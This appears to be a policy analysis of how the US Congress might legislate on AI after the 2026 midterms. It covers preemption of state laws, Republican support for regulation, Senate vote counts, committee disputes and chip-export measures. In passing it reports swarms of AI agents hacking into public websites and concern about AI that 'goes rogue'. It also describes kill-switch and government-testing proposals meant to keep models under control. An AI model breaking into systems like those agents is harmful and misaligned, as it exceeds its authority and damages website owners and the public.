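The Senate plan that Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar discussed would also set a ceiling on state laws, perhaps a much broader one. Its effect on California would depend on whether it overrides only state laws about catastrophic risk or every state law that mentions AI. None of the leading bills in late 2026 is a moratorium on state laws like the one the Senate rejected, though the White House's March proposals come closest.

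### A possible bargain

A federal law could give both sides most of what they want if it barred stricter state rules only on the testing, auditing and reporting of catastrophic risks from frontier models. Developers would follow one set of rules on those subjects. States would give up some authority over them in return for federal rules stronger than anything they could enforce alone. They would keep their laws on children, fraud, privacy and the everyday use of AI.

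Some critics of the June draft have described similar terms. In a commentary published by the Institute for Law & AI, Charlie Bullock opposed the draft as written but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step." Americans for Responsible Innovation also favors narrow, conditional preemption.

The most important condition is timing. Suppose Congress passed a ceiling in March 2027 that displaced existing state laws at once but gave developers a year to publish their safety plans, as the July FRONTIER Act does. California's requirement would end in March 2027, and the federal one wouldn't begin until March 2028. For that year, the ceiling would work like a moratorium on state laws. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping each state rule in force until its federal replacement applies. It could also make the ceiling expire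 after three years, as in the June draft, so that states regained their authority if Congress let the federal rules become outdated.

The White House would also have to give something up. A federal standard strong enough to satisfy California's supporters probably needs an office that writes and enforces rules, and the March proposals oppose creating one. Democrats who prefer a federal minimum would have to accept that a future governor couldn't go further than federal law on frontier safety. They have less reason to do so now that they are about to control both chambers, but they still need Republican votes and probably Trump's signature.

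Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the midterms to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but thinks they could bring a federal standard. An early sign of a deal would be published text from the Senate talks that limited preemption to frontier risks and kept state laws in force until federal rules replaced them. Another would be Obernolte signing on to the November FRONTIER outline while it still preserves stronger state laws, because a Republican who has argued for national uniformity would then have accepted a federal minimum. It would be even better evidence if Trahan restored a narrow ceiling to win him back and kept the support of the state legislators who opposed the June draft, since that would show agreement on the bargain itself.

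Cruz will lose the Commerce Committee chair in January, and Cantwell would normally take it. They led opposite sides of the fight over the moratorium on state AI laws, so a preemption clause sponsored by both would be hard for either party to dismiss. Another attempt to add a broad ban on state AI laws to a must-pass bill would suggest that the parties had not agreed on preemption.

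## How much Republican support there is for regulation

Democrats will start the new Congress with 54 to 56 Senate seats, so on most bills they will need four to six Republicans to end a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 11 to 13. At least six Republican senators have supported some kind of AI regulation, but it is much harder to find six who support the same kind, and some of the best-known supporters are about to leave the Senate.

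### Josh Hawley

Hawley, of Missouri, whose term runs until January 2031, has gone further than any other Republican in Congress in backing AI regulation. His bill with Blumenthal would have the government test frontier models. It was almost a year old in September 2026, when current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI went public with their fears. The two senators then pressed congressional leaders for a vote. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes their letter: "Industry-led evaluations are not enough."

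As chair of a homeland security subcommittee, Josh Hawley also opened an investigation into OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident in July and asked experts at a hearing "who is held liable when AI goes rogue?", according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026).

Hawley's other bills would stop companies from training models on copyrighted works, make them disclose layoffs caused by AI, and limit minors' access to chatbots. Axios reports that Hawley, who has young children, became more convinced that Congress must regulate AI after talking with parents whose children were harmed after using chatbots. In March 2026, after jury verdicts over harm to children, he said Congress should ban AI chatbots for minors, according to Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026).

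On data centers, he and Blumenthal introduced the GRID Act in February. In March he and Warren urged the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, to make data centers report their energy use every year. The week after the election, he called for a moratorium on data centers and urged Senate Republicans to act in the six weeks before they lost their majority.

Most of this record predates the election, which is a good reason to think Hawley means it. He also opposed the state-law moratorium in 2025, when his party's leaders and the White House wanted it. His call for a data-center moratorium is weaker evidence because he made it in response to Republican losses, with little time left to pass anything. It also goes further than the GRID Act, since a moratorium would stop even a company that supplied its own power. The two positions are consistent only if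 the moratorium is a pause until a rule like the GRID Act takes effect.

Newsweek found only two other Republican senators who might join Hawley, Roger Marshall of Kansas and Jon Husted of Ohio. Marshall said in July that he would "certainly support" local moratoriums because "people in Kansas are on fire." Husted sponsored the Senate version of the Ratepayer Protection Act. Supporting a town's right to refuse a data center, or asking states to consider a rule on electricity costs, is a much weaker position than stopping construction nationwide. Democrats won both men's seats in November. Hawley will still have his vote in January, but he will lose his subcommittee chair and the two colleagues whose views on data centers are closest to his.

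### Other Republicans who favor oversight of models

Ted Cruz of Texas and John Thune of South Dakota matter more to the vote count than Hawley does, because other Republicans are more likely to follow them. Cruz's term runs until 2031 and Thune's until 2029. In September, people close to the talks told Gold that the bill Cruz and Thune were negotiating with Amy Klobuchar was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Cruz said its purpose was to address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats," which is narrower than Hawley's concern with agents that break into computer systems. Cruz and Thune have gone further than stating general support, but with no published text, they haven't committed themselves to particular duties.

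John Kennedy of Louisiana, whose term runs until 2029, has a bill requiring a "kill switch" for AI. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, reported in mid-September that he planned to ask for unanimous consent, which passes a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects. The companies would control the switch, so the bill would not let anyone else stop a model. Kennedy thought a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the election and probably in the lame-duck session too. He may have been referring to the lack of time rather than the merits of such a bill, so we can't infer from his remark how he would vote in 2027.

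Three House Republicans have backed specific rules. Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, although he hasn't joined Lori Trahan's stricter revision. Celeste Maloy of Utah has gone further by co-sponsoring the SAFE AI Act, which would let the commerce secretary block a release. Nathaniel Moran of Texas wants a kill switch that the government could order companies to use.

Other Republicans have mostly limited their support to public statements. Erin Houchin of Indiana spoke publicly in favor of disclosing incidents. Russell Fry of South Carolina and the Democrat Suhas Subramanyam are founding a caucus for small AI businesses. One of its aims is to start work on a federal framework, but Fry could take part in that and still prefer very light rules.

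Every House seat was on the ballot in November. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), published the day after the election, does not include any of these five among the defeated Republicans, but its list was incomplete.

### Data centers, children and exports

Republicans who want data centers to cover their own costs have mostly preferred the mildest version of the idea. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee introduced a bill in March to write the White House's ratepayer protection pledge into law. Gabe Evans of Colorado, who sponsored the Ratepayer Protection Act in the House, lost his seat, as Husted did. Blackburn's Senate term runs until 2031, but she ran for governor of Tennessee in 2026 and would have to give up her seat to become governor.

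Her interest in AI extends beyond electricity bills. In 2025, when she abandoned her deal with Cruz over the moratorium on state AI laws, she said the deal did too little for "kids, creators and conservatives," according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Her concern for children's safety might lead her to support a law on chatbots but not audits of frontier models.

The two parties have already legislated together to protect people from specific harms. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, describes the Take It Down Act as the most prominent AI measure to pass. It bans publishing intimate images, including AI-generated ones, without the subject's consent. Cruz and Klobuchar, the senators negotiating over catastrophic risks, sponsored it together in the Senate. But almost nobody defends the harm it addresses, and it didn't give the government any say over how companies develop models.

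Jim Banks of Indiana, who holds his seat until 2031, wants tighter limits on chip exports. Hawley also has a bill that would bar American developers from advancing AI capabilities in China, according to a tracker by the law firm Steptoe (2026). A senator who wants to restrict exports may be unlikely to support oversight at home. If the reason for keeping chips from China is to stay ahead, it can also be a reason to oppose anything that slows American developers.

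### Divisions earlier in the year

These differences were visible well before the election. In March, Axios listed children's online safety, copyright and data centers as subjects that divided Republicans. On children's safety, some wanted to make platforms liable for harm, while others preferred transparency and parental controls.

That month the House Judiciary Committee planned a markup of a bill by Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, that would keep data-center permits in force during court challenges to their environmental reviews. The committee postponed the markup at the last minute. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican on the committee, had said he would vote no because "no industry deserves special treatment under the law," and that other Republicans were also uncomfortable with the bill. Someone familiar with the committee's thinking told the Washington Examiner that the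 delay was procedural (*Republican AI push hits internal resistance over data centers*, 2026).

Massie's objection does not show support for regulation. He wrote that if the rules were too onerous, Congress should "repeal them for everyone." A Republican like him might help Democrats defeat special treatment for data centers and then vote against new rules for data centers.

Republicans were also split over preemption. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming said that even those who wanted a federal law to override some state laws didn't agree on how far it should go, according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026).

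Newsweek and NOTUS reached different conclusions about how divided the parties are on AI. Newsweek rated every member of Congress from 1, an AI skeptic, to 5, an AI booster, using votes and public statements. The parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, and differed sharply only on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. NOTUS also tried to record how every member felt about AI and called its results "strikingly partisan."

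Republicans and Democrats could have similar averages and still vote differently. A party with half its members at 1 and half at 5 has the same average as a party with everyone at 3, but only the divided party would give many votes to strict rules.

### The 2026 races

Candidates and outside groups spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned data centers, and Democrats outspent Republicans by more than three to one, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), an Associated Press story. The story says data centers weren't among the top issues for most voters. Democrats often used them to talk about the cost of living, which was a larger issue.

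In the Ohio Senate race, for example, Sherrod Brown, a Democrat and former senator, called Husted "the face of data centers." In one ad he said that one of the world's largest data centers was going up in Wood County because Husted "gave away $2.5 billion" to outside corporations and billionaires. Husted could cite his ratepayer bill, which Trump had said he would sign, but Senate Democrats blocked it about five weeks before the election, which Brown won.

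Ohio is probably the best evidence that a Republican can lose a seat over data centers. The state has more than 200 of them, and Brown made them central to his campaign. But he had already represented Ohio in the Senate for 18 years, and Democrats did well almost everywhere in 2026, so he might have won without the issue.

In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews ran ads calling Senator Darline Graham "Data Center Darline" and won one of the night's most surprising victories. Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, sees the influence of data centers in the Democrats' surprise win in New Jersey's 2nd congressional district.

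Newsweek reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans it counted as defeated, or 87%, had booster scores. For the Senate, it counted two boosters among five defeated Republican incumbents and gave the share as 60%, though two of five is 40%.

The House figure needs to be compared with the share of all House Republicans who were boosters, which Newsweek didn't do. If 190 of the 220 Republicans elected in 2024 were boosters (an invented figure), and voters removed 15 Republicans without caring about AI, about 13 of the 15 would be boosters. If only half of House Republicans were boosters, 13 or more of the 15 would be boosters by chance less than once in 250 tries.

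The first possibility may be closer to the truth, because Newsweek seems to have applied the label "booster" loosely. It counted Husted as one, though his overall score was only 3.2 on a scale with a midpoint of 3. A Republican could qualify without supporting data centers especially strongly, and the overall score also covers other subjects, such as national security.

Newsweek's analysis doesn't show that supporting data centers made a Republican more likely to lose. Newsweek doesn't report controlling for other factors, and a fair test would have to account for how closely divided each district was, how much each side spent, and where the candidates stood on other issues. The article lists Trump's approval, affordability and corruption among the campaign's main subjects. Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, adds the conflict with Iran, according to Newsroom America's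 *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). Newsweek also made its count the morning after the election, when it had 15 House defeats to work with.

The defeats of Evans and Husted make the lesson for other Republicans even less clear. Both had sponsored ratepayer protection bills, but Newsweek still counted them as boosters. A Republican still in Congress could conclude that the two should have supported a stricter bill, or that they would have lost whatever they did.

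The races for governor provide better evidence of movement. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks opposition to data centers, found that 32 of 34 winning candidates supported stronger regulation or restrictions, and 12 supported bans or moratoriums. At most two of the winning Republicans were not among the 32. In Wisconsin, the Democrat David Crowley came to support a moratorium under pressure from a Republican opponent. Republican candidates evidently thought the issue would win votes, though a governor can restrict data centers without wanting Congress to regulate AI.

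### Ballot measures and polls

Voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers in November, 21 of them in Ohio. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that voters supported restrictions or bans in all but one. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

The measures varied. The Ohio cities of Conneaut and Defiance banned data centers using more than 25 megawatts, while Granville and Hubbard banned them altogether. One Wisconsin measure requires voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million. Some of the seven Illinois measures were advisory questions.

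Other counts differ slightly. More Perfect Union, a progressive media organization, counted 47 measures. Its article *The Midterms’ Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, 2026) states in one place that all but one passed, with eight still being counted, and in another that 44 passed. It also reports that 77% of the 265,967 votes on these measures favored some restriction.

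That is well under 1% of the votes Americans cast in a midterm election, and the places that held these votes weren't typical, because a town is most likely to vote on data centers when somebody wants to build one there. The results still help gauge Republican opinion, because some of the towns are very conservative. Piqua, Urbana and Upper Sandusky, which all approved outright bans, are in Ohio counties that Trump won by more than two to one in 2024, so the bans couldn't have passed without many Republican votes.

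An October poll by Bowling Green State University found that 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers. Trapnell doesn't give the result by party, but assuming Republicans were 45% of the people polled, more than a third of them must have favored the ban, even if everyone else did too. The real share was probably higher, since it's unlikely that every Democrat and independent favored it.

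In a Gallup survey from the spring, about seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their own community. Gallup asked only about local construction, so the result doesn't establish Bernie Sanders's claim, written after the election, that most Americans want a data-center moratorium.

Polls about data centers are also weak evidence of support for testing models. In a more relevant NBC poll released in March, 57% of registered voters said that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, and 26% felt positive about AI. Voters' worry makes a vote for oversight less risky for a Republican senator, but the poll doesn't show whether voters want federal examiners or would punish a senator who voted against them.

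### Money from the AI industry

Republicans who support AI rules risk making well-funded opponents. Much of these opponents' political spending goes through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

Political spending by AI interests had a poor record in 2026. AI and cryptocurrency interests put millions of dollars into several Illinois primaries in March, and many of the Democrats they preferred lost. Graham received $4.5 million from AI interests, more than any other candidate according to Newsweek, and her opponent used her ties to data centers against her. Newton wrote that pro-AI super PACs and Elon Musk, who spent nearly half a billion dollars over the election cycle, got almost nothing in return.

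Musk was trying to elect Republicans in a year when voters turned against them, so their defeats don't show that the money doesn't work. His spending may have made some of those defeats narrower. Donors can also influence members who avoid the subject so that they never face a hostile ad. Still, a Republican who worried in 2025 that AI money would end his career has less reason to worry now. For a Republican in a safe Republican state, the greater danger is a primary opponent endorsed by Trump.

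### From support to votes

Republicans supported regulation in principle before the events of 2026. The House task force of 2024 had 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, and its report made 85 recommendations. "All 24 of us co-sponsored" them, Don Beyer told NOTUS. But neither chamber has held a floor vote on a bill to test or audit frontier models, so Republicans have been able to favor safeguards without choosing between a particular rule and the president's wishes.

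Republicans have had to take a position on data centers. The House's near-unanimous vote for the ratepayer bill is very weak evidence that they support regulation, because the bill was voluntary. The Senate's vote for BAAJA in November is better evidence. Democrats held 47 seats, so at least 15 of the bill's 62 supporters were Republicans. Those Republicans accepted mandatory grid payments, but the White House supported the bill, and it also sped up construction, which many of them already wanted. In a bill on frontier models, the equivalent attraction would probably be a limit on state laws.

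A crisis can also change votes. Solender points to the laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and gun safety that Congress passed in 2021 and 2022, after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. Between 15 and 19 Republican senators voted for each of them. That would be more than enough for an AI law, but President Biden wanted to sign those bills, and in 2027 Republicans might have to vote for one that a president of their own party had promised to veto.

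The best early evidence of a real shift would be Republican names on a published bill that sets requirements for AI companies and consequences for refusing to meet them. Hawley in the Senate and Maloy in the House have already put their names to such bills. If Cruz and Thune published a text that let the government block an unsafe model, Democrats could plausibly find the rest of the four to six votes they need. Another call for guardrails, or another bill that lets the company decide whether to shut off its model, would be much weaker evidence.

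It would also help to know each senator's conditions. A senator who will support testing only if the law overrides every state AI law can't yet be counted as a vote for a bill that most Democrats could accept. The vote to end debate is a better test of support than the vote on final passage, because a Republican can vote against ending debate and still promise to support the bill on final passage, or vote for it then if it is certain to pass.

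## How quickly the Senate can act

According to the *New York Times*, Congress may not act on AI soon because it legislates slowly and its committees fight over who should lead. Ruben Gallego blames the structure of Congress, which he says "cannot match the speed of it." Faisal quotes this remark without saying where it first appeared.

The Senate's floor rules explain only a little of the delay. Opponents who use every tactic available can hold up a bill with 60 votes for about a week if the Senate stays in session, or perhaps two with weekends and amendments. Senators vote on a motion to end debate two days after the majority leader files it, and if it passes, opponents can talk for up to 30 more hours. They can force this once on the motion to take up the bill and again on the bill itself. BAAJA, the permitting and data-center bill, passed the Senate 16 days after the election, and the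 House accepted the Senate's text 12 days later. But the House had already passed an earlier version, and senators from both parties had written the new one together.

Most of the time needed to pass a bill in the Senate goes into finding a text that 60 senators will support. In September 2026, a few senators tried to find one for AI safety in the weeks before an election.

### The September talks

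On September 10, Gold reported that a bipartisan safety bill might be a week away. Amy Klobuchar was negotiating it with Ted Cruz and John Thune. In the Republican Senate, Cruz could schedule a markup in the Commerce Committee and Thune could schedule a floor vote.

The following week brought competing proposals instead. On September 15, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed three: Kennedy's bill, the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill and a proposal from Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence. None had a date for a vote. Hawley and Blumenthal demanded one in a letter to congressional leaders, arguing that swarms of AI agents hacking into public websites had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage agents could do, according to Solender. But Thune, who controlled the floor, was working on a different bill.

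On September 16, Everett and Gold described the window for action before the election as "essentially shut." Kennedy wasn't sure whether anyone would object to his request for unanimous consent. Johnson had signaled that the House would do nothing on AI before it left for six weeks, so even a bill that passed the Senate would have had to wait until after the election.

In late September, *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) found little agreement among lawmakers on what to do about AI. *'Dumbfounds us all'* (News From The States, 2026) reported on September 28 that the only measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a weak one on electricity costs. Two days later, the voluntary ratepayer bill fell three votes short in the Senate.

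The safety talks had also stopped by then. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on September 29 that Cruz and Klobuchar expected no committee action before the election. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Cruz said. He said he was frustrated that any markup would have to take place in the lame-duck session.

The main disagreement was over who would run the safety tests, according to the Reuters reporting that Stan summarized. Each choice favors different committees. If the Commerce Department runs the tests, Cruz's committee has the best claim to oversee them. Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Energy Department, which would give the Energy and Natural Resources Committee a claim. Mark Warner chose the NSA, which would involve the Intelligence and Armed Services committees. Senators may therefore be arguing about both policy and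 committee jurisdiction, which makes Faisal's attempt to blame only one less convincing.

The lack of consensus in September is weaker evidence of a slow Senate than it first appears. The negotiators had less than three weeks, the House was about to leave, and President Trump had just called the danger a hoax. Roll Call linked the lack of consensus to his opposition. Even a faster Senate would have faced that opposition and the House's departure. The lack of an agreed text is a more lasting problem because senators still have to decide who runs the tests.

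### The votes a bill needs

If every Democrat in the Senate votes for a bill, the party needs this many Republicans:

| Democratic seats | To end a filibuster (60 votes) | To override a veto (67 votes) |
|---|---|---|
| 47 (until January) | 13 | 20 |
| 54 | 6 | 13 |
| 55 | 5 | 12 |
| 56 | 4 | 11 |

Democrats now need fewer than half as many Republicans to end a filibuster as they did before the election. Overriding a veto is still far harder and would take 13 of the 46 Republicans if Democrats have 54 seats, or 11 of the 44 if they have 56.

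House Democrats can pass a bill alone, but overriding a veto takes 290 votes. If the roughly two dozen districts that changed hands gave Democrats a net gain of 25, they would have 240 seats and need 50 of the 195 Republicans. In both chambers, an override requires votes from about a quarter of the members of the president's party.

Ending a filibuster takes 60 votes however many senators attend, so a supporter's absence has the same effect as a no vote, whereas overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those who vote. BAAJA passed the Senate 62–33, which would have been enough to end a filibuster but two votes short of overriding a veto.

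The figures in the table also depend on every Democrat voting yes, which is unlikely on a bill that has to attract Republicans. John Fetterman has already sided with the administration against a data-center moratorium, and some Democrats would reject a bill that displaced too many state laws. If the party has 54 seats and accepts a ceiling on state laws that wins over eight Republicans but loses three Democrats, the bill gets 59 votes, one short of the 60 it needs.

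### The dispute over a new committee

Several Democrats want a separate committee for AI. On September 29, the day news broke that the safety talks had stalled, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan select committee to coordinate policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Gallego had already filed his resolution for one. In his November letter, John Hickenlooper proposed a select committee that would "complement the work of our other relevant committees," according to his office.

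Chris Van Hollen answered that letter with his own plan. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reports that he would create a bipartisan joint committee of senators and representatives and give existing committees more power to oversee the industry. Before the election, Ted Lieu privately suggested a bipartisan select committee in the House to Democratic leaders, Solender reported.

Which committees would lose jurisdiction depends on whether the new committee could send bills to the floor. The Senate's Special Committee on Aging can investigate and hold hearings but can't send legislation to the floor, while the Select Committee on Intelligence, created in 1976, can do all three.

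An AI committee without legislative power would take no bills from existing committees, though it would compete with their chairs for witnesses and attention. Gallego's subpoena power would make it useful for investigations. A committee with legislative power would take the most from the Commerce Committee, which Maria Cantwell is about to lead. She has reason to resist, because her committee would lose one of its most important subjects. The Judiciary Committee could lose bills on liability and copyright, and the Banking Committee could lose chip exports.

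A joint committee would probably threaten committee chairs less, because today's joint committees can't send legislation to the floor. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could, from 1946 until 1977. Van Hollen also wants to strengthen existing committees, which suggests he doesn't mean to take bills away from them.

A new committee with legislative power could speed up a bill by holding one set of hearings and one markup. If a testing bill now has to satisfy four committees, each chair can delay it. The new committee's staff would also come to know the subject well.

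Creating a new Senate committee would take time. Opponents can filibuster the resolution, so supporters would need 60 votes or a deal with Republicans. Party leaders would then have to choose members, and the committee would have to hire staff. Existing chairs might also put off their own AI bills until they knew who would be in charge. A joint committee would take even longer, because the House would have to agree to it.

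Chuck Schumer tried a different way to bypass the committees when he was last majority leader, and the results weren't encouraging. In 2023 he organized a series of meetings with experts and companies, much of it held in private. Hickok and Rotenberg call the secrecy "a consequential mistake" in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026). They had objected to it in a letter to Schumer in June 2023.

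The process produced a bipartisan roadmap about 11 months later, in May 2024. Axios (2024) reported that the roadmap left the legislation to the regular committees, that the Commerce Committee rescheduled a markup several times, and that Cruz objected to several of the bills. That December Schumer still described his talks with Johnson as productive, but the Congress ended without a law on frontier models.

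Public hearings might have built more support outside the Senate, and they would have left a record for the next Congress. But senators on the Commerce Committee disagreed about the bills themselves, so secrecy doesn't explain the trouble there. A select committee that could only investigate would face the same problem, since it would have to hand its findings to Cantwell and the other chairs.

The choice of majority leader may matter more than any new committee, because a leader can bring a bill to the floor without sending it through committee. Van Hollen has promised to advance bipartisan bills on safety, affordability and national security, including mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies. Schumer, who was expected to become majority leader before Van Hollen challenged him, named protection from higher energy costs among his priorities, according to Claims Journal. Either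 man could stop a dispute over committee jurisdiction from keeping a bill off the floor, though he could not supply the Republican votes.

### The lame-duck session and a separate bill in 2027

A frontier AI law before January is very unlikely. In early December Congress had about four weeks left, including the holidays, and a bill would need the votes of 13 Republican senators. Kennedy had doubted in September that Congress could do it, and Cruz had mentioned only a markup, which is several steps away from a law.

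Republicans also have more reason than Democrats to act in December. That month is Cruz's last chance to shape a bill as chair, and Trump might find a law written by Republicans easier to sign. Klobuchar and other Democrats have little reason to accept terms that they could improve a month later. They would settle early only if they thought the danger was too urgent to wait or that Trump would reject anything stronger.

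A separate bill in 2027 would start with friendlier committee chairs and need fewer additional votes to reach 60. The Take It Down Act, the law on intimate images, is a rough guide to how long it could take. That law took about 11 months from its introduction in June 2024 to Trump's signature in May 2025. The House didn't act before the first version lapsed, so the Senate had to pass it twice, both times without a recorded vote. Almost nobody opposed it and the president wanted to sign it, neither of which would be true of a bill that lets officials block the release of a frontier model.

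Sponsors could move faster by starting from existing text. The July FRONTIER Act has been public for months, and the SAFE AI Act is available as a draft. If a majority leader took either bill straight to the floor, it could pass the Senate in the spring with support from at least four to six Republicans. Trump could still veto it, and no change in Senate procedure would prevent that.

### Chip exports and the annual defense bill

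Sponsors can use the annual defense authorization to put pressure on the president, and its recent use for chip exports is an example. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) sets out the terms of the three bills involved.

Jim Banks's AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's advanced Blackwell AI chips for at least 18 months. It also targets Chinese companies that use such chips remotely in data centers abroad, and would give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent overseas. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and would give partner countries 150 days to align their own controls.

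A similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, failed in 2025. Nvidia lobbied against it with the White House's support, and Congress left it out of that year's defense bill.

Banks tried again in 2026 and had the AI Overwatch Act in the Senate's defense bill by mid-July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The Senate moved slowly after that. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) shows that by mid-October the full House had passed its defense bill, but the Senate's had cleared only the Armed Services Committee.

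A scandal then helped the chip measures. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned in the week of November 10 over an affair with a suspected Chinese spy and returned 11 days later. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported on November 10 that all three measures were candidates for the final defense bill. According to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the affair and Huang's testimony to Congress revived the push for limits.

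On December 3, Tim Scott of South Carolina, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add the three bills to the defense package. Politico, quoted by Political Wire, reported that Scott had never before signaled support for them. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and Faisal says Scott's was the last approval needed. Negotiators were expected to release the final text within days. As of December 4, both chambers still had to pass the finished bill, and Trump still had to act on it.

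Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace there was up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass. That may be too low now that Scott has agreed. But last-minute changes are still possible, and Steinhauser expected lawmakers to make concessions.

Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a research group in Washington, told Marketplace that Trump will have to sign "almost anything" in the defense bill because he wants more defense spending and money for the war with Iran. That is a little too confident, because Trump vetoed the defense bill in December 2020, partly because it didn't repeal a law that shields websites from lawsuits over what their users post. Congress overrode him by 322–87 in the House and 81–13 in the Senate. So attaching a measure to this bill doesn't guarantee a signature, but it can give the measure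 the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, which it couldn't get by itself.

The sponsors of the chip measures couldn't avoid the committee system by using the defense bill, because Scott's approval still mattered. Negotiators also softened the MATCH Act, replacing a complete ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement that companies such as ASML get American permission. A measure can still fail late, as the GAIN AI Act and the plan to override state AI laws did in 2025.

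Rules for frontier models would be harder to attach than limits on chips, because they could slow American developers rather than Chinese ones. Warner's proposal for NSA testing, or a version of the Cruz–Klobuchar bill limited to biological and nuclear threats, would be easiest to defend as military policy. A general licensing system for AI would look out of place, so opponents would have more reason to demand its removal.

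The defense bill is also slow. Committees usually draft it in the spring and summer, and Congress often finishes it in December. A testing requirement attached to the next one would probably become law near the end of 2027. A spending bill might pass sooner, but a fight over AI could then delay funding for the whole government, so party leaders would be more cautious about including the requirement.

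### What forecasters expect

Casey Newton compares the push for AI rules with Congress's failed attempts to legislate on social media. The comparison is useful partly because those bills failed at different points in the legislative process.

In February 2022, Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn introduced the Kids Online Safety Act, which would have required platforms to take reasonable steps to protect minors from certain harms. The Senate took almost two and a half years to pass it, by 91–3. House leaders had doubts about the bill, and the House didn't vote on it before that Congress ended.

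The American Innovation and Choice Online Act, an antitrust bill aimed at the largest technology platforms, cleared the Senate Judiciary Committee in January 2022 with votes from both parties. Its supporters believed they had enough votes to pass it, but Schumer, then majority leader, never brought it to the floor. Giella reports that Van Hollen, in his AI plan, names the bill as one that deserves full Senate consideration. This may be a criticism of Schumer, whom he is trying to replace.

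But Congress did pass one major social media law quickly, the 2024 act requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban in the United States. The House passed the bill eight days after its introduction, leaders put a revised version into a foreign-aid package, and President Biden signed it 50 days after the original introduction. Like the chip measures, it was aimed at China and attached to a larger bill. Newton's comparison therefore supports doubts that broad rules for American developers will pass quickly, but it is a poor guide to narrower measures based on national security.

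AI may also be a stronger political issue than social media was. Hickok and Rotenberg cite NBC exit polls in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Claims Journal mentions an October Reuters poll in which most voters wanted new AI regulations. Senators therefore have more to fear from doing nothing, though a law that doesn't address frontier models may satisfy voters who are angry about electricity bills.

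Ed Mills, who manages policy research at the investment bank Raymond James, is more optimistic. "The probability of legislation is much higher than people anticipate," he told Reuters after the election. He thought a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition, and that Democrats could try to add AI rules to must-pass bills. His forecast had no number or date, and it could mean anything from a modest provision in a defense bill to a broad law passed over a veto.

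The autumn's events partly support him. The September warnings didn't produce a safety law, but the November scandal helped move the chip bills within weeks. Banks had a bill ready and a legislative vehicle for it, while Cruz and Klobuchar were still arguing about what to put in theirs. A crisis in 2027 would probably most help a measure whose text senators had already negotiated.

Shakeel Hashim's forecast of a law in early 2027 is the most ambitious of the three. If "early" means by the end of March, Democrats would have about 12 weeks to take over the committees, agree on a text with at least four to six Republican senators, pass it in both chambers and get Trump's signature. That is enough time for the floor procedures, but it might not be enough to agree on who runs the tests unless the Senate talks make real progress before January or a serious incident forces the two sides to settle.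 If senators are still arguing about it in the spring, a law would more likely pass as part of the defense bill at the end of 2027.
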